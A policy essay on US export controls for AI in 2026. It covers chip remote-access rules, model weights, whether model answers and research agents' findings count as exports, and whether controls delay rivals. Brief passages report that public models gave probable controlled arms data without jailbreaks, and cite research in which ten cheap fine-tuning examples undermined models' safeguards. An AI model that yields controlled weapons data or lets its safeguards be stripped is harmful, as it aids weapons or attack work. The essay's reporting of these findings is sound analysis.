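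The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November as an interim measure, with public comments open until January. Its new section 744.24 requires a licence to send advanced chips abroad if the exporter knows they will go into a data centre that provides a significant amount of computing to certain companies. The companies covered have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. BIS decides each application case by case. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media, do not count.

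Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule applies when the chips available to these customers have a combined total processing performance above 12 million. BIS calculates this measure from the number of operations a chip performs per second and how many bits each operation handles. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, scores a little under 16,000, so the limit is about 760 of them, far fewer than the leading companies use to train a model. The rule adds together the chips in data centres that are linked to work as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting a customer across several sites.

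The rule still applies after a chip has been delivered. Suppose a Japanese data centre buys 5,000 advanced chips to serve Japanese banks, then a year later rents 2,000 of them to a Chinese AI company. The data centre needs a licence at that point, even if it bought the chips second-hand and never dealt with an American supplier. The usual exemption for foreign goods with a small share of American parts does not apply. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about the legality of those earlier arrangements could be challenged.

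A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American parents are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The rule also formally repeals most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, including its unenforced control on model weights.

In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made the unusual announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. The title refers to "super intelligence", or SI, because US rules now use that term in place of "artificial intelligence", under an executive order called *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. In these rules the term covers ordinary present-day AI, and an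 "advanced SI semiconductor" is what earlier rules called an advanced AI chip.

### Access and equipment compared

The table applies the cloud opinions and the two 2026 measures to five cases. It assumes that the June order is still in force and that the data centres abroad are in Japan, so the special licences for the five named countries do not apply.

| What happens | Cloud opinions | June order | November rule |
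|---|---|---|---|
| A Canadian in Toronto asks Fable to draft a contract | No export | Licence needed | No effect |
| A Chinese engineer at Anthropic in California uses Fable through the ordinary app | No export | Licence needed | No effect |
| A Chinese company rents 2,000 H100s in Japan | Renting is not an export | No effect | Licence needed |
| The same company rents 200 H100s in Japan | Renting is not an export | No effect | Below the threshold |
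| The same company rents 2,000 H100s in Virginia | Renting is not an export | No effect | Apparently none, because the chips stay in the United States |

The last row is an obvious gap. Before the rule appeared, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) warned that if the government restricted rentals only in foreign data centres, Chinese firms would consider renting from American ones. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS close both routes. Without it, BIS can control what foreign data centres do because their chips are shipped abroad, but it can't use that basis for American data centres. American cloud companies do operate under American law, though, so investigators can get their records more easily.

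An AI company can cut off access to its model quickly. Anthropic did so in hours, and its customers kept only the answers they already had. BIS has no direct control over chips in a Japanese data centre, so it depends on the operator to refuse Chinese customers or apply for a licence. Its main leverage is that the operator will want more American chips, and this is weaker against a company that can buy Chinese ones.

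Checking customers is easier under the November rule than under the June order. A data centre that rents out hundreds of chips at a time has a limited number of large customers and can investigate who owns them, though some will hide behind shell companies. Under the June order, Anthropic would have had to establish the nationality of hundreds of millions of people. If the order had covered only large customers with Chinese or Russian parent companies, Anthropic might have been able to comply without shutting out everyone else.

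But limits on chips only make it harder to train a large model or to run one for many users. They don't stop someone from getting a single dangerous answer from a model that an American company runs. The November rule would not have addressed the flaw that worried officials in June, and the June order would not have stopped a Chinese laboratory from renting chips in Japan and training a model with the same abilities.

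## How far the rules reach an AI system that does research

AI companies increasingly use their own models as researchers. These systems, called research agents, propose changes to how a model learns, write the code, run the experiments and report what worked. Export law has no category for research agents, so a lawyer would have to consider separately an agent's weights, the code and methods behind it, its answers, and what foreign staff learn by using it.

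### The weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has tried only once to control model weights as such. In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, it published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule limited exports of advanced chips and added an entry to the Commerce Control List, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models, meaning those the public cannot download. The *Framework* gives two reasons for controlling weights. A model's basic design and supporting code are often public, or easier to reconstruct than the weights are to train, and anyone who steals the weights can send copies around the world at once.

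The entry covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. BIS used the amount of computing as a rough measure of a model's ability. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), the threshold was about double what the most advanced models had used by then, so the entry covered no existing model. A company generally needed a licence to send a covered model's weights to any country, and BIS would refuse by default if the recipient was headquartered outside the United States and 18 close partners. Companies headquartered in the United States or one of those partners could receive weights without a licence, even at an office elsewhere, if they stored them securely and outside the embargoed countries. The entry also covered weights that foreign companies trained abroad on controlled American chips, according to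 the regulatory text reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

Several exemptions narrowed the control. Permanent foreign employees of companies based in the United States or a partner country could work with the weights. The rule put no new limits on people who used a model through an app or a programming interface. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were exempt. So was any closed model whose training took less computing than someone would need to match the best open one, which meant that the real threshold would rise each time a developer released a better open model. (A company could not escape by taking an open model and training it much further in secret. The control applied once the extra training passed both 2.5 × 10^25 operations and a quarter of the total.)

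Research that reduces the computing needed for training is a reason to lower the threshold. If a model needs 1.5 × 10^26 operations and someone finds a method that halves that, the next company can train an equally capable model with 0.75 × 10^26 and stay below the threshold. If the computing needed falls threefold each year, the rate that Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues cite in their draft treaty, matching a model that was just above the threshold in January 2025 would take only about a ninth as much computing two years later. BIS could have adjusted the threshold, but it would have had to keep lowering it as training became more efficient, while open models kept raising it.

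On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would rescind and replace it. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told officials not to enforce the rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The text stayed in the regulations, though, and Pillsbury describes companies as left to decide for themselves how much risk to run. That November, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to decide whether the press release was itself a rule. The question became moot on 19 November 2026, when BIS's interim rule on chips formally repealed most of the framework, including 4E091, the control on model weights, as Morrison Foerster reports. That control had been in the regulations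 for 22 months, and BIS noted in the interim rule that the framework had "never been enforced".

Unpublished weights are still subject to the EAR. They have no entry of their own, so they presumably fall into the residual class, EAR99, unless a developer has specially designed the model for a listed item such as a missile seeker. An exporter of EAR99 weights needs a licence only for embargoed countries, barred parties and dangerous end uses, or if BIS sends a letter requiring one, as it did in June. So an American company could apparently send the weights of its best model to an ordinary commercial firm in Shanghai without a licence, although it would need one to send the chips to run the model on. Officials would surely send a letter if they heard of such a plan, but the protection comes mostly from the company's own interest, since the weights are the most valuable thing it has and it is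 unlikely to send them.

#### Weights that anyone can download

A company that gives its weights away has no such interest. BIS has long considered posting software where people abroad can download it to be an export, according to a client alert from the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). But the EAR's exclusion for published information covers open weights, and BIS described its 2025 exemption for them as consistent with its general practice.

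The guidelines for the government's voluntary review of new models are also lenient toward open models. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported for the *Wall Street Journal* that they exempt open models made by American companies. The reporting describes an attempt to make AI safe without slowing innovation. The exemption is still strange, because nobody can withdraw weights that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas a company can withdraw a hosted model in hours, as Anthropic did in June. The best argument for the exemption is that the government sees open models' abilities first in a closed model, but this holds only while open models are weaker than the best closed ones, as they usually are now.

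### Code and training methods

Most general know-how about training models falls outside the control lists. SIPRI's *Regulating transfers of AI algorithms, training data and models* explains that basic learning algorithms would seldom count as "required" for a listed item, even where the finished model is controlled, because they have so many uses. The same algorithm may train both a missile's target-recognition software and a spam filter, so it isn't specifically responsible for the missile's listed performance.

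Training data are more likely to qualify as required technology, because people select and label them for a purpose. A set of radar images that an arms maker has labelled to train one type of missile to recognise ships is much closer to required technology than a large, general collection of ordinary photographs. SIPRI notes that many arms producers prepare such data themselves or commission them, which makes classification easier.

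A secret method for training general-purpose models is therefore subject to the EAR but usually falls in the residual class. 4E091 probably would not have changed this. Know-how is "required" if it takes an item past its control threshold, and the threshold in 4E091 was based on how much computing a developer had used. A method that saves computing moves a model further below that threshold.

### The answers

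Someone trying to make a missile part wants answers from a model and has little use for its weights or training methods. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing law covers those answers, because the definitions of controlled information in both the EAR and the ITAR depend on its content, not on whether a person or a machine produced it. That seems right as a reading of the text.

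The article reports a test by the Law Reform Institute, working with a specialist who had previously analysed for the State Department whether particular items fell under the arms rules. They asked publicly available models from four leading American developers straightforward questions about several categories of item on the US Munitions List, the ITAR's control list, and did not try to trick the models past their safeguards. Each model produced information that would probably count as technical data for at least one category.

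This shows that it can happen, but not how often, and the article does not give the number of questions it took. Nobody built anything from the answers, so some may have been wrong. The institute withholds the categories to avoid giving others a guide, which is sensible but prevents outsiders from checking the specialist's judgement.

#### When public facts add up to something unpublished

Models learn largely from public material, and both sets of rules mostly exclude public information. Many answers only repeat that material, but a model can also combine facts that nobody has put together before.

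Suppose three published papers each describe one step in making a listed ceramic. A user asks a model to combine them, and it works out a firing schedule that none of the papers contains. The papers remain free for anyone to read, but if the schedule is what gives the ceramic its listed strength, it is unpublished required technology. Sending it to one user does not publish it, because the exclusion for published information covers information available to the public at large. The ITAR are stricter, since their "public domain" covers only information released through certain channels, and text that a model learned from an ordinary website may not have come through one of them.

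The hard part is deciding when a combination is new. A competent ceramicist might have worked out the same schedule in an afternoon, and it would be odd to control what any expert can infer from published sources. A model that ran thousands of simulated firings, by contrast, would have discovered something new. According to Just Security, neither BIS nor the State Department has given authoritative guidance on where the line falls.

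#### Who the exporter is

Export law penalizes exporters, so applying it to an AI system requires deciding who the exporter is. The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with the authority to "determine and control" the sending of an item out of the country. A foreign user who asks the model a question is the recipient. Just Security concludes that, for a closed model, the most defensible choice of exporter is the company that built it, runs it and gave the user access. The company's intentions would not matter much, because civil liability is strict, and the company would not automatically be excused if a user tricked the model.

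The cloud opinions leave room for doubt about whether an AI company is the exporter. The company could argue that it only provides a tool, like the owner of a wing-simulation program that a foreign engineer uses remotely. But a model may supply the design itself, whereas the engineer brings a design to the simulator. That difference seems large enough to make the company the exporter in the ceramic example, though this is less clear when a customer gives a research agent its own data and asks it to find a pattern.

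Compliance would be very difficult in either case. An expert may need hours to classify one technical document, and whether a transfer is allowed also depends on the recipient's country, which users can misreport. A company could refuse every question that touches a listed subject, but this would rule out much of engineering. Just Security recommends strict expectations for the most sensitive fields and looser ones elsewhere, with allowance for what foreign models already offer. This is close to Bucy's short list and would be better than leaving each company to guess. Unlike the engineer at the whiteboard, an AI company can also log the model's answers and who received them.

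### Foreign staff

Employees may get more out of an AI system than customers do. A Just Security article points out that companies use models internally before release, when they may lack the safeguards of the public version, and that internal models may also be more capable. If a foreign employee in California asks one about a listed item and receives unpublished know-how, the company may have made a deemed export, as it would if a colleague had answered. The article suggests using the technology control plans that defence firms and universities already have, with logs of what staff ask internal models. These plans were designed for workplaces that keep controlled material in a few rooms and folders. An AI model might produce such material in response to almost any question, so companies would have to rely mainly on the logs.

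Export controls are a harder problem for people who test models for dangerous knowledge. According to Lawfare, the ITAR cover some biological agents and related technical data, with few exemptions. An American tester may therefore need authorisation even to talk informally with a foreign colleague about whether a model could help someone turn an agent into a weapon. The rules can thus slow efforts to find out whether models spread such knowledge, even though they are meant to stop it from spreading.

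### One discovery, five things that could happen to it

Suppose a research agent at a laboratory in San Francisco finds a training method that halves the computing needed for a given result. At a threefold saving each year, halving is worth about seven and a half months of the field's ordinary progress. The laboratory keeps the method secret, so it is subject to the EAR, and because it is general it falls into EAR99. It makes no difference that no human invented it. (If the laboratory had intended from the start to publish it, the exclusion for fundamental research would probably apply.)

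A French engineer on a work visa reads the agent's report. This is a release, so the laboratory has made a deemed export to France, but the laboratory needs no licence. It normally wouldn't need one for a Chinese engineer either, because EAR99 technology can go to China unless the recipient is a barred party or the end use is military intelligence or a weapons programme. If the French engineer had a green card, there would be no export.

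The engineer's team then copies the report to the company's office in Dublin. This is an ordinary export to Ireland, again without a licence. In Dublin the EU's regulation applies too, but it also works from a list, and the method isn't on it. Neither set of rules would normally require a licence for the Dublin staff to explain the method by telephone to a customer in Brazil.

If the laboratory instead publishes the method on its website, the method is no longer subject to the EAR. A Chinese institute on the Entity List can then read it, although the laboratory might have needed a licence to e-mail it to the same institute before publication.

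Next, the laboratory sells access to its agent, and a customer in Singapore asks for help with an expensive training run. The agent recommends the secret method, perhaps because the laboratory trained it on internal records or because it rediscovers the idea. Using the agent is not an export under the cloud opinions, but the answer probably is, because it contains unpublished technology and goes to Singapore. That export needs no licence unless the customer is barred or has a dangerous purpose. If the customer is a front for a listed company, the laboratory could face a civil penalty even if it did not know this. The laboratory has a more pressing reason to filter such answers, because they give away its trade secret.

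The laboratory will most likely keep the method secret and use it on its next model, which would otherwise have cost twice as much. That model becomes the next research agent and looks for further savings. Nobody has exported anything, except through what foreign staff read during the work.

The table compares the method with the weights of the laboratory's best model. It assumes a closed model above the old threshold, a permanent employee, and no barred party or dangerous use.

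| What happens | The method, now | The weights, under the 2025 rule | The weights, now |
|---|---|---|---|
| A French engineer in San Francisco gets access | Deemed export, no licence | Staff exemption, no licence | Deemed export, no licence |
| The laboratory sends a copy to Dublin | Export, no licence | No licence if the storage is secure | Export, no licence |
| The laboratory posts it publicly | Outside the EAR | Exempt as open weights | Outside the EAR |
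| A customer in Singapore uses the agent | The answer is probably an export, no licence | No new limit on remote use | Remote use is not an export |
| It stays inside and speeds up the next model | No export | No export | No export |

The 2025 rule would have added a requirement in only one of these five cases, the secure storage in Dublin. It would have mattered far more if the laboratory had sent the weights to a Brazilian company, the kind of transfer the rule was meant to control.

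### What stays at home

The last row of the table shows the main limit of export law here. A licence can be required only for a transfer to a foreign country or a foreign person. No export occurs when an American citizen in Ohio gets arms-related technical data out of a model, or when an American laboratory doubles the pace of its own research. Most of the research at the companies with the most capable systems involves no transfer of this kind.

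The closest thing to a check is a voluntary review of up to 30 days, in which the government can examine an advanced model before its public release (AP, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm*, 2026). HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) puts "voluntary" in quotation marks, because the government can threaten immediate export controls if a company declines. But a model that a company uses only for its own research has no public release to trigger this review. The guidelines Ramkumar describes also select models by their cybersecurity and hacking abilities, so a model that excelled at AI research but not at hacking might never be selected.

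Officials could still use export law to put pressure on a laboratory's internal work. The June letter covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and a laboratory that depends on foreign researchers would suffer badly if many of them suddenly lost access to its best model. Anthropic's commitments, which covered models it had not yet built, show what a company may agree to under such pressure. This is a crude way to govern research because it works by removing the researchers. A direct rule on what American laboratories may investigate or publish would need a new law and would face the free-speech objections raised against such rules since the 1970s.

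### Do controls still buy time?

Defenders of controls can accept all this and reply that they never meant to stop American research. Bucy wanted to keep a lead for as long as possible. On that view, a control on weights or methods is worth having if it makes others take longer to catch up.

For anyone who can make do with an open model, the gap between closed and open models is a rough upper limit on that delay. AI researcher Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) used benchmark scores to estimate that the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale, and that the best American open model was about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

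An average in months can hide a large difference on a particular task. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a test that the British and American governments ran in July on Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same family. In one part, models tried to turn 41 known flaws in a piece of browser software into working attacks. The best closed models achieved the most serious outcome, running code of their own choosing, on an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 finished once in ten attempts and the strongest closed models six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have got less out of them than these scores suggest. Still, a government worried about serious attacks had more to protect that summer than the average suggests.

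Export controls on know-how did not create most of this gap. Companies keep their weights secret for commercial reasons, and BIS never enforced its control on them. Limits on chips probably matter more. A control on weights would add delay only for the few people who could otherwise have got them from the company.

#### Whom the delay affects

Delay also does harm if it falls on the wrong people. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) models a laboratory deciding how widely to release an AI system useful for both attack and defence. If the laboratory withholds the system, well-funded adversaries look for a substitute by stealing weights, training on the system's answers or buying access through intermediaries. Defenders, such as hospitals or volunteers who maintain free software, also look for one but have fewer ways to get it. Each group finds a substitute at a constant average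 rate, λ, so the chance that it has one after t years is 1 − e^(−λt).

Commey's baseline assumes that adversaries find a substitute for the model at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70, so their average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year, 61 per cent of adversaries and 50 per cent of defenders would have a substitute. Releasing the model at the start would therefore have given it to the 39 per cent of adversaries and 50 per cent of defenders still without a substitute. If both groups gain equally from having it, release helps defenders more whenever adversaries find substitutes faster.

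Commey does not conclude that laboratories should release everything. Amateur attackers have almost no other way to get such a model, so release gives them nearly the full benefit of it, and nobody can recall the weights afterwards. Commey compares four policies, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted release, and finds that each is best for some values of the inputs. The rates in this analysis are assumed, not measured, so it is more useful for showing what to estimate than for deciding which policy is best.

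One of the four policies gives trusted defenders a head start before wider release, which resembles the limited return of Mythos 5 to approved American organisations. A head start helps only if the defenders put the model to use before adversaries get a substitute. If defenders take three months on average and the window lasts six, the chance of success is about 74 per cent at Commey's rate for adversaries. If they take a year, as a large hospital system might, it falls to about 32 per cent.

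In the model, each group also finds its substitute independently. A strong open release breaks this assumption because it reaches attackers and defenders on the same day. If such releases keep arriving three to seven months behind the closed models, neither group waits much longer than that for general abilities, and the difference between their waits shrinks. The effect of a control then depends mainly on who has access during those months. A control on weights does little harm to defenders, who can keep using the AI model through the company's servers. The June order was worse because it immediately cut off defenders in allied countries, while a capable foreign intelligence service had other options.

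It may also push those defenders elsewhere. Woodward and Rogoyski advise smaller states to hedge against another American cut-off by using open-weight models, among other measures. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) goes further, arguing that restriction without a supervised alternative mainly moves use to places where nobody is watching. Its evidence includes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of American AI chips. This is good evidence that people evade controls on chips, but weaker evidence about models, because a customer who loses access to a model can often switch to another lawful provider. Gomes also cites research in which ten training examples, costing under 20 cents, were enough to undermine a model's safeguards. The researchers did this to both open models and closed models that customers can retrain, so keeping weights secret does not by itself protect the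 safeguards.

The 2018 export control act already requires officials to consider some of this before they list an emerging technology. They must look at how far foreign countries have developed it, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would limit its spread. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, applies these factors and concludes that many controls on AI software would be ineffective, which she thinks explains why agencies have imposed so few. A three-month gap supports her on the first factor but does not settle the third, because a control that delays the most dangerous abilities by half a year may be worthwhile even if it has no effect on the rest.

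#### What a few months are worth

How long a control delays a rival also depends on how fast the field is moving. At a threefold yearly saving in computing, a laboratory three months behind on methods needs about 1.3 times as much computing as the leader for the same result. If research agents doubled that pace, it would need about 1.7 times as much. A short lead would then matter more than it does today, which strengthens the case for guarding methods closely. But each secret would also stay useful for less time, since a rival with a good agent could find the same saving sooner.

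Export law is poorly suited to protecting methods of this kind, because most of them are classified as EAR99 and can go almost anywhere without a licence. BIS could list them, but it would have to describe each one well enough for companies to recognise it, and a public description of an unpublished method would reveal part of it. BIS could instead impose the control by writing privately to one laboratory. In either case the laboratory could still use the method itself, and delaying its rivals would extend its lead by months.
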